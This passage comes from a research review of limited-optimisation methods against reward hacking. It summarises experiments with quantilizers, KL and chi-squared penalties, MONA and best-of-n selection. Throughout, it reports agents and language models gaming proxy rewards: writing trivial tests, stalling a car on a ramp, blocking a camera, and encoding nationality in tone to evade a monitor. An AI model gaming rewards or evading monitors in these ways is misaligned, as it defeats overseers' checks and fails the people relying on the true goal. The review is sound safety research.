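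The proof guarantees that the agent does its task but, unlike Taylor's theorem, does not limit hidden harm. A different agent could hit the same average by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising the total. If told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, such an agent might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the temperature averaged over the two outcomes is exactly the target.

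Safety has to come from how the agent chooses among the plans that meet its target. Usually only one or a few plans will maximise a score, but many will hit a target, so the agent can use separate safety criteria to pick one. SatisfIA suggests criteria that need no detailed knowledge of human values, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings, how novel its behaviour is and how much power it has to alter the world drastically.

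Even a simple preference for plans whose results vary less will make the robot avoid the bus, which has a variance of 4.25, and choose between walking and staying at home, which has a variance of 1.25. If its target is two to four apples, it could walk to the market and buy three every time.

A target can also cover several quantities at once. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* explains that designers could set a range for the number of apples and a limit on the money spent. The robot then can't meet one target by neglecting the other, but it can still neglect anything that has no target.

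This design is appealing because it needs neither a trusted base distribution nor a utility function. But it does need safety criteria that track real harm, and these are proxies too. An agent that searched for the plan with the lowest measured impact could exploit flaws in the measure, just as a low-impact AI could. The designers can reduce this risk by having the agent pick at random among plans that are safe enough, which applies soft optimisation to the safety criteria.

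Two of SatisfIA's working hypotheses are that good general criteria exist and that people must write the decision rule into the program by hand and keep it separate from whatever the system learns about the world. The second rules out building the system as a single large neural network that learns how to act, the way developers build most AI systems today.

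## Experiments in simulated tasks where the true goal is known

Taylor's theorem bounds the harm a quantilizer can do in the worst case. To find out what limited agents do in ordinary cases, researchers run simulations in which they define both the proxy and the true reward. They train an agent only on the proxy, then score its behaviour on both. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy might be the average speed of the cars and the true reward might be short journeys.

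These experiments need to compare the limited agent with at least two others. One maximises the proxy without a limit, and the other follows the base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the task. If the limited agent does better on the true goal than the first but not the second, it has avoided disaster but is not useful, because its owners could have kept the base policy. Some researchers also train an agent on the true reward to find out how much improvement was possible.

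If two agents differ only in the limit on optimisation, experimenters can attribute the difference in true reward to that limit. They can't show that real proxies fail in the same way or as often, because they chose the flaw in the proxy. This choice can be arbitrary. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, while *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does the reverse. Both teams found that training on the proxy led to a poor true reward, but neither result indicates which mistake a hospital would make.

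### Capability and sudden drops

Pan and colleagues tested whether a flawed proxy does more harm when the agent is more capable. They wrote nine proxies for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and others left something out or measured the wrong thing. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

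The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so tests on smaller networks alone would have given little warning. In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy is average speed. Small networks merge the car, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks stop the car on the on-ramp and leave it there. Average speed rises because the many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

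Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. With an Atari proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving a traffic agent more precise control of its acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, also tended to lower the true reward slightly. These results suggest that limits on an agent's controls or sensors can reduce harm, as can limits on its search.

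Greater capability did not always hurt. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the original game.

A more recent experiment suggests that greater capability does not always lead to more harm. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models small grid puzzles that other researchers had designed in 2017 to test AI safety. The models saw the grid as text and a list of possible moves, but were not told the aim. In a boat race, they earned reward for crossing arrow tiles, while the hidden true reward measured progress around the track. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off one arrow, and scored 12.7 on the hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it moves, completed laps and scored 48.4. A version of the same model without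 the long reasoning scored −9.1, so in this case more reasoning helped.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the proxy rewards. At every size, training raised the proxy score without improving the hidden one. Adjusting a bonus for random behaviour, a common way to soften optimisation, did not fix this. Their explanation is that the models were competent enough to find a rewarded behaviour straight away, and settled into it before they discovered the safer alternative. If so, stopping training earlier would not help either, because the models never pass through a stage of good behaviour.

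One puzzle tests whether an agent avoids being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on it, but the score meant little. The model's written reasoning showed that it had walked into the tile that triggers the interruption because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

### When to stop training

If true reward rises and then falls during training, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak, but designers usually cannot measure the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule they can use without measuring it, as long as they know roughly how far the proxy might be from the true reward.

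The rule comes from treating each policy as a point in space, whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. All the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

At first, training on the proxy moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. Moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

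Suppose the designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and the next step of training makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward is on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the step. The step then lowers the true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, so training should stop as soon as

cos φ < sin θ.

The left side is how much the step increases proxy reward for a given change in behaviour, as a fraction of the increase from a step straight in the proxy's direction. Training stops when this fraction falls below 50% if θ is 30 degrees, or below about 17% if θ is 10 degrees.

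The researchers tested this in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly connected states. They generated a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to make a series of proxies. Without the rule, the true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

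The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. The loss is this large because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most would still rise. In about four fifths of the experiments, the true reward would not have fallen if training had continued. The rule therefore makes sense mainly where a fall would be much worse than a mediocre result.

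The stopping rule also depends on the designers' choice of θ. A value that is too large only stops training sooner than necessary, but one that is too small can leave the agent as badly off as with no rule. The experimenters could calculate the angle between the true and proxy rewards because they had written both. Real designers would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour.

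### Quantilizers and other soft choice rules

In the best-known test of quantilizers, from 2019, Carey collected recordings of people playing three simple games, ranked the recordings by proxy score and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q. For comparison, one agent imitated all the recordings and another maximised the proxy by reinforcement learning.

| Game | Proxy | True reward | What the maximiser did | Recordings |
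|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | The game's score | The score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely | 380 |

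The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, which simply copied people, but those with larger values of q were not much better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

The amount of data may be part of the reason. The top 1% of the recordings is about 38 games of Hopper, but only nine of Mountain Car and four of Video Pinball. A network trained on four games will probably copy them badly. Taylor's theorem assumes that the quantilizer has access to the whole base distribution, whereas Carey's quantilizers had only a small sample of it.

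Training a quantilizer by reinforcement learning might avoid throwing away so much data. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a plan Benjamin Kolb wrote for the 2025 AI Safety Camp research programme, proposes to do this by smoothly capping the agent's total reward. The agent starts from a trusted reference policy and has little to gain from exceeding the cap, so it stays close to that policy once its score is good enough.

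Kolb's plan also gives two reasons why this is harder than it sounds. First, the cap applies to the total reward over a whole game, so the agent has to keep track of what it has already earned. Second, high scores can come from luck. If a quantilizer keeps only the highest-scoring games, and the players in those games bought winning lottery tickets, an agent that copies their choices will buy tickets too but win less often. An existing algorithm corrects for this, though Kolb expects the correction to need further work. He planned to test the method on games with deliberate loopholes and on small language models, but the project does not appear to have published any results.

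Jobst Heitzig, who proposed the SatisfIA project, has since worked on a different soft choice rule. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a robot whose goal is to increase people's power to get whatever they might want. For example, a person who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The robot gives each action a a negative score Q(a), where a score closer to zero is better, and takes the action with a probability proportional to

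(−Q(a))^(−β).

If two actions score −1 and −2, a robot with β = 2 takes the better one 80% of the time. With β = 10 it does so 99.9% of the time, and an infinite β would make it a maximiser.

In all five runs of a gridworld test, the robot got a key, opened a door and stepped aside in the required order. This is encouraging for the goal, but Heitzig and Potham did not compare the soft robot with one that maximises the same score, so the test is not evidence that softness helped. Their rule has no base distribution, so it lacks a quantilizer's cap. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the measure of human power further.

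### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want in ordinary circumstances. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. By this definition, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times, because human drivers' journeys take less time when traffic is faster. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

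This definition leads to a guarantee based on the chi-squared divergence, an alternative to KL divergence:

χ²(P‖B) = Σ P(x) · [P(x)/B(x)] − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is the average factor by which the agent's choices have become more likely, minus 1. Unlike KL divergence, it grows enormously when a very rare event becomes much more common. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell to 0.0004 bits, but the chi-squared divergence for the same change was about 100 million.

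To see how the guarantee works, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change in behaviour cannot raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the rise in the proxy, and the rest must be real. Dividing by r gives

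true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem also requires the agent to enter only situations that the base policy sometimes reaches.

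The penalty can apply either to single actions or to how often the agent visits each situation. RLHF usually penalises changes in the choice of actions. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every dose differs little from the base policy in any single action, but the small differences accumulate and push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each situation. They train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and the agent loses reward for behaviour that this network identifies as different.

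Earlier results from Pan and colleagues support this. The researchers tried to detect harmful policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. In the task where large networks left the car on the on-ramp, one detector rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The table shows the true reward agents earned in four of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and blood sugar figures are in thousands. In the tomato world, a robot waters plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

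| Agent | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood sugar | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
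| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the disaster that followed from maximising the proxy. In the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks, penalties on actions left the agent about as good as the base policy. With a chi-squared penalty on visits, the agent achieved about 85% of the available improvement in the traffic and blood-sugar tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. A limit that prevents harm in two tasks can therefore sacrifice much more of the available improvement in one than in the other.

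The choice between chi-squared and KL mattered most in the tomato world and little for blood sugar, where nearly all of the benefit came from penalising visits instead of actions. In another version of the pandemic test, which counted only the situations visited and not the actions, KL did slightly better than chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried both penalties on a language model. Chi-squared did slightly better there, but the "true" reward in that test was only a larger reward model.

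These figures are probably optimistic because they use, for each penalty, the strength that performed best on the true reward, which real designers would not know. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also found that agents with the chi-squared penalty still entered some situations that the base policy never reached, where the theorem does not apply. The second network had received too little training to recognise these situations, and training it more thoroughly substantially reduced how often agents entered them.

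Liu and colleagues also propose a different training goal. Their agent prepares for the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation r, which gives the guarantee

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example with r = 0.8 and a divergence of 1.5, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.33 to 0.38 standard deviations. It also lets researchers choose a setting without consulting the true reward, by picking the agent with the best worst-case score.

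In the same simulations, their agents had better worst-case scores than agents trained with the original penalty, and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case scores are not surprising, since they trained the agents to optimise that score. Their worst-case figures also exclude runs that entered situations unknown to the base policy, although they report separately how often this happened.

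Designers could instead try to improve the proxy, but a proxy learned from feedback can fail too. In the tomato world, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 1,800 comparisons between pairs of runs. Runs in which the robot visited more tomatoes were always better, so the model learned to reward the robot whenever it entered a square with a tomato. The robot then stayed on one such square and left the other plants dry. Using feedback to repair an existing proxy avoided this error.

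### Shorter planning horizons

Some forms of reward hacking take several steps, the first of which pays off only later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that true reward falls less when agents are short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns short-sightedness into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces credit for the later rewards with the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be later. An agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer.

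*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that most proposals for limited optimisation had not been tested in frontier AI systems, and calls this method a notable exception. Farquhar and colleagues used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash for two of their three experiments.

In the first experiment, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which it could pass without solving the problem. The short-sighted model earned less of the proxy reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. Both models received the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from how far ahead each was trained to optimise. The set-up was artificial in that the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer",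 because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

In the second experiment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to evade the monitor by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, so that the tone conveyed the nationality. The short-sighted model did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

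The third experiment varied the horizon. An agent in a small grid world was meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the game. The agent could earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. It learned to do this with a long horizon, but did the task as intended with a horizon of one step and accurate approval. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent failed to do the task at all with a very short horizon, but it still behaved well at a range of intermediate horizons.

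The method has no effect on cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The approval must also not depend on what happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed copy of the loan model, the hidden signals about nationality came back.

The method also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo played and experts at first took for a mistake. A short-sighted agent would probably never learn such a move, because its overseer would not have approved of it. They wrote in 2025 that systems at the time probably did not need the method, and recommended closer monitoring first.

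The approval in the grid world came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which real overseers will not have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval from simple learned models. In the original data, a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of games, while a short-sighted one never did and completed the task in 99.9%. With learned approval, the best agent also never blocked the camera, but it completed the task in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so longer training could lead it to complete the task more often or to cheat more often.

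## Experiments with language models and learned reward models

In a traffic simulator, researchers can write the true reward as a formula. For a chatbot, the true reward is roughly how good people would find its answers on careful reflection. Collecting enough human judgements to measure how this changes under optimisation would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model in place of human judges.

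In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which researchers at OpenAI had trained on real human preferences, as the truth. They had this "gold" model choose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

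### The overoptimisation curves

With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, measured with natural logarithms (one unit is about 1.44 bits). The average gold score, counted from the original model's average, is then

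best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The number α measures how much the first steps of optimisation gain, and β measures how quickly the gains turn into losses. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. For a reward model with half the β, the peak would be at d = 4 and twice as high.

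Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise harder against them before the results got worse. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size.

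The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its initial answers were better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This differs from Pan and colleagues' simulations, where larger networks often did more harm. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so the difference may not mean much.

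#### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues also trained models with KL penalties of various strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the original, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the model settle closer to the original, which had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

A penalty of this kind can therefore keep a model from going past the peak, but it does not raise the peak. At a given distance, the penalised models had higher proxy scores with no measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

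KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it moved the model further before the gold score fell. A limit of 10 units, for example, could be strict for reinforcement learning and loose for best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

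The formula also gives a rough estimate of what developers gain by renewing the proxy. Suppose they divide the total distance d into k equal stages and, for each stage, collect new judgements and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single reward model. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it gives a reason to follow Neth's strategy of stopping and looking for a better proxy.

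### A gold standard that is itself a model

The gold model also makes mistakes, and probably made one in an example from Gao and colleagues. They asked a model, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of a hundred, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles, and the gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the sponge.

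The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how far the large one departs from what people want. The models may also share mistakes, because they have the same design and the small ones learned from the large one's choices. If both overrate confident answers, for example, the large model's gold score will keep rising as the answers become more confident and less accurate. The true quality of the answers may then peak earlier than the gold score does.

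The gold score measures the quality of an answer. A low score means that a typical human judge would probably dislike the answer because it is wrong, rambling or beside the point. Each experiment scores single answers to ordinary requests, so the curves don't show how quickly the risk of serious harm grows with optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the same reinforcement learning formula on methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. It used a different measure of quality, how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to reference answers. The formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore still occurred without a separate reward model, and correcting for the length of answers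 did not remove it and may have made it worse.

### How many answers to choose from

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the choice of n in best-of-n using ε, the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the base model's ordinary answers.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so the reward model's average squared error can grow by at most a factor of n. If its root-mean-square error was ε before selection, its average error on the chosen answers is at most ε√n. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, this limit is 0.2 for n = 16. For n = 400 it is 1, the largest error possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

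A larger n also makes it more likely that a good answer is among those drawn, and the expected loss from not having drawn one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The n that best balances the two effects grows roughly as (1/ε)^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error. Halving that error therefore justifies choosing from only about 1.6 times as many answers. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow in proportion to √n, so n must be tuned carefully.

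They propose a more cautious rule, which separates the number of answers from the strength of selection:

1. Draw N answers and score them with the reward model.
2. Calculate a cut-off c from the scores and a chosen caution setting β. A larger β gives a lower cut-off.
3. Drop every answer that scores below c.
4. Choose among the others at random, with probabilities proportional to how far each score exceeds c.

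Like a quantilizer, this rule never makes an answer more likely than a fixed multiple of its base probability, and the multiple depends on β, not N. In Gans's example with three possible answers, a β of 0.05 would produce the good answer about 95% of the time and the hack 5%, for an average quality of 0.88. Drawing more answers would not change this, whereas best-of-50 had an average quality of 0.58.

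Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The true reward is whether the answer is correct, so this test does not depend on a gold model. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the base model, Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models. Both rules could draw up to 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Cautious rule |
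|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Only the difference for the weakest reward model is clearly larger than the margins of error. With that model, choosing from thousands of answers was worse than taking the first one, and the cautious rule avoided the loss without adding much benefit. With the two best reward models, choosing from thousands of answers did no harm and the cautious rule brought no improvement. Many of the differences on two other benchmarks were also too small to be significant. The comparison is slightly biased towards the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues used the β that worked best for each task.

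#### Finding the peak

A single best n makes sense only if the average true reward has a single peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that this average changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling, so an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to overoptimisation.

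Their rule, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It first converts each proxy score into a percentile u between 0 and 1. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, best-of-n has an average quality of

∫ r(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. HedgeTune finds the n at which this stops rising.

Suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile under the reward model, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. A single random answer then has an average quality of 0.45. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers works best at n = 4, where the average is 0.62, and at n = 50 the average is only 0.07. If only the top 1% are worthless, the best n is about 10, with an average of 0.81. Even a small region of bad answers at the top therefore limits how many answers are worth sampling.

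Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with Pythia models. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated one reward model as the gold standard and used it to train much smaller proxies. When overoptimisation occurred, HedgeTune found a setting at or near the peak gold score. When the proxy conflicted with the gold score from the start, it was best to ignore the proxy and use the base model.

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with an adjustable preference for higher proxy scores. In an artificial test where proxy and true scores disagreed on only the top 5% of answers, it raised average quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

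HedgeTune needs true scores at least once for calibration, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a more expensive reward model or a language model acting as a judge. The calibration is weakest for the highest-ranked answers, where it matters most. Best-of-1,000 usually picks an answer from the top few thousandths, but a calibration sample of 1,000 answers contains only a handful of those.

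The right amount of selection may also differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate how heavy the tail of the reward scores is for each prompt. Their method selects strongly when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy, in line with Kwa and colleagues' theorem about rare and enormous errors. Like a cap on the reward, this caution misses good responses when the extreme scores are accurate.

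Limiting n sacrifices relatively little quality, even with a good proxy. *From Curiosity to Caution* calculates that if the proxy were perfect and true quality followed a bell curve, best-of-n could gain at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The best of 100 answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Stopping at 100 therefore keeps about two thirds of the gain available at 10,000, with a hundredth of the computation.

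### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can optimise a language model by training its weights, selecting among its outputs, or rewriting its instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares how each method exploits a flawed proxy. Its main comparison is a calculation with five possible outputs and two proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
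|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is accurate for common outputs but badly overrates the two rare ones, d and e. Proxy B overrates the most common output, a, which is worthless.

With proxy A, best-of-n gives the following results, which follow from Wahi's numbers.

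| n | Chance of d or e | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 28% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 56% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 87% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

True reward more than doubles by n = 8 because selection at first mostly replaces a and b with c, the best output. After that, it mostly replaces c with d and e. Between n = 8 and n = 100, the proxy score rises by 22% while true reward falls by more than half, to below its level without selection.

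A quantilizer with q = 0.2 would do better than any n in the table, with an average true reward of 0.79. It would produce c 80% of the time and never produce a or b. But its performance also depends on choosing q well. With q = 0.04, it would produce only d and e, and the average true reward would fall to 0.36.

Wahi models training with the formula for the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. As the KL penalty weakens, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi considers. Wahi models prompting by assuming that a new instruction can shift behaviour only in one direction and by a limited amount. This keeps the prompted model from concentrating on e, and its true reward ends at 0.60.

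With proxy B, this apparent safety disappears, and no limit short of ignoring the proxy would help. The limited prompt can easily make output *a*, which is already common, even more common, and true reward falls to about 0.04. Best-of-n lowers true reward from the start, to 0.18 at n = 2. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 or less would produce *a* every time, for a true reward of zero.

Developers could tell these two proxies apart by checking ordinary outputs. Under the base distribution, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with true reward, and proxy B has a correlation of −0.43. Developers would correctly conclude from this check that they should not use proxy B at all, but they could not tell from it that problems with proxy A start soon after n = 8.

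#### Distance and direction

Wahi also shows that one model can move further from the base model than another and yet exploit the proxy less. Suppose the base model produces three outputs with equal probability and the proxy overrates only the second. One model produces the first output 70% of the time. Another raises the second output from 33% to 40%. The first model moves more than twenty times as far in KL divergence, but it produces the overrated output less often than the base model does.

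*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against imperfect checkers, makes the same point that KL penalties limit how much a model changes, not the direction of the change. They guarantee that cheating stays rare only if it was rare to begin with and the allowed divergence is small. For example, if a model initially cheats 1% of the time, a limit of 0.1 nats still allows it to cheat about 8% of the time.

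For prompts, developers often limit the number or length of edits, which is even less direct. One added line can change a model's behaviour completely, and many small edits can add up. However, people can read prompts and restore older versions. Prompting, selection and training can also reinforce each other. A prompt may make a trick more common, selection may then favour it, and training on the selected outputs may make it permanent. A limit on selection alone would not account for the prompt's effect.

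#### Evidence from real models

Wahi reports no new experiments with language models and takes the real cases from earlier work. In one, an automatic process rewrote a prompt to get more approval from a language-model judge. The share of explanations it accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt copied vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. In another, faulty labels led the process to delete correct compliance rules from the prompt. The first case shows useless optimisation and the second shows harmful optimisation, but neither traces a whole curve or compares the three methods.

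*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested prompt optimisation on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. One optimiser, GEPA, produced strong gains on the tasks it had optimised for, but weak or negative effects once the researchers added new ones. The original tasks were a proxy for general skill at command-line work, and GEPA had overfitted to them.

### Test suites and other checkers

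When developers train models to write code or solve mathematics problems, the reward often comes from a program that checks the result. Such a checker can still accept wrong answers, though it seems more reliable than a reward model. Random mistakes tend to average out over training, but a weak test suite rewards the same wrong program every time.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much harm this does. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, once with the original tests (about three per problem) and once with about a hundred stronger tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and neither run used a KL penalty. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and repeated the experiment with two other small models.

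The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs. But the models trained on weak tests were only 0.20 points worse on new problems, and Zhang could rule out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

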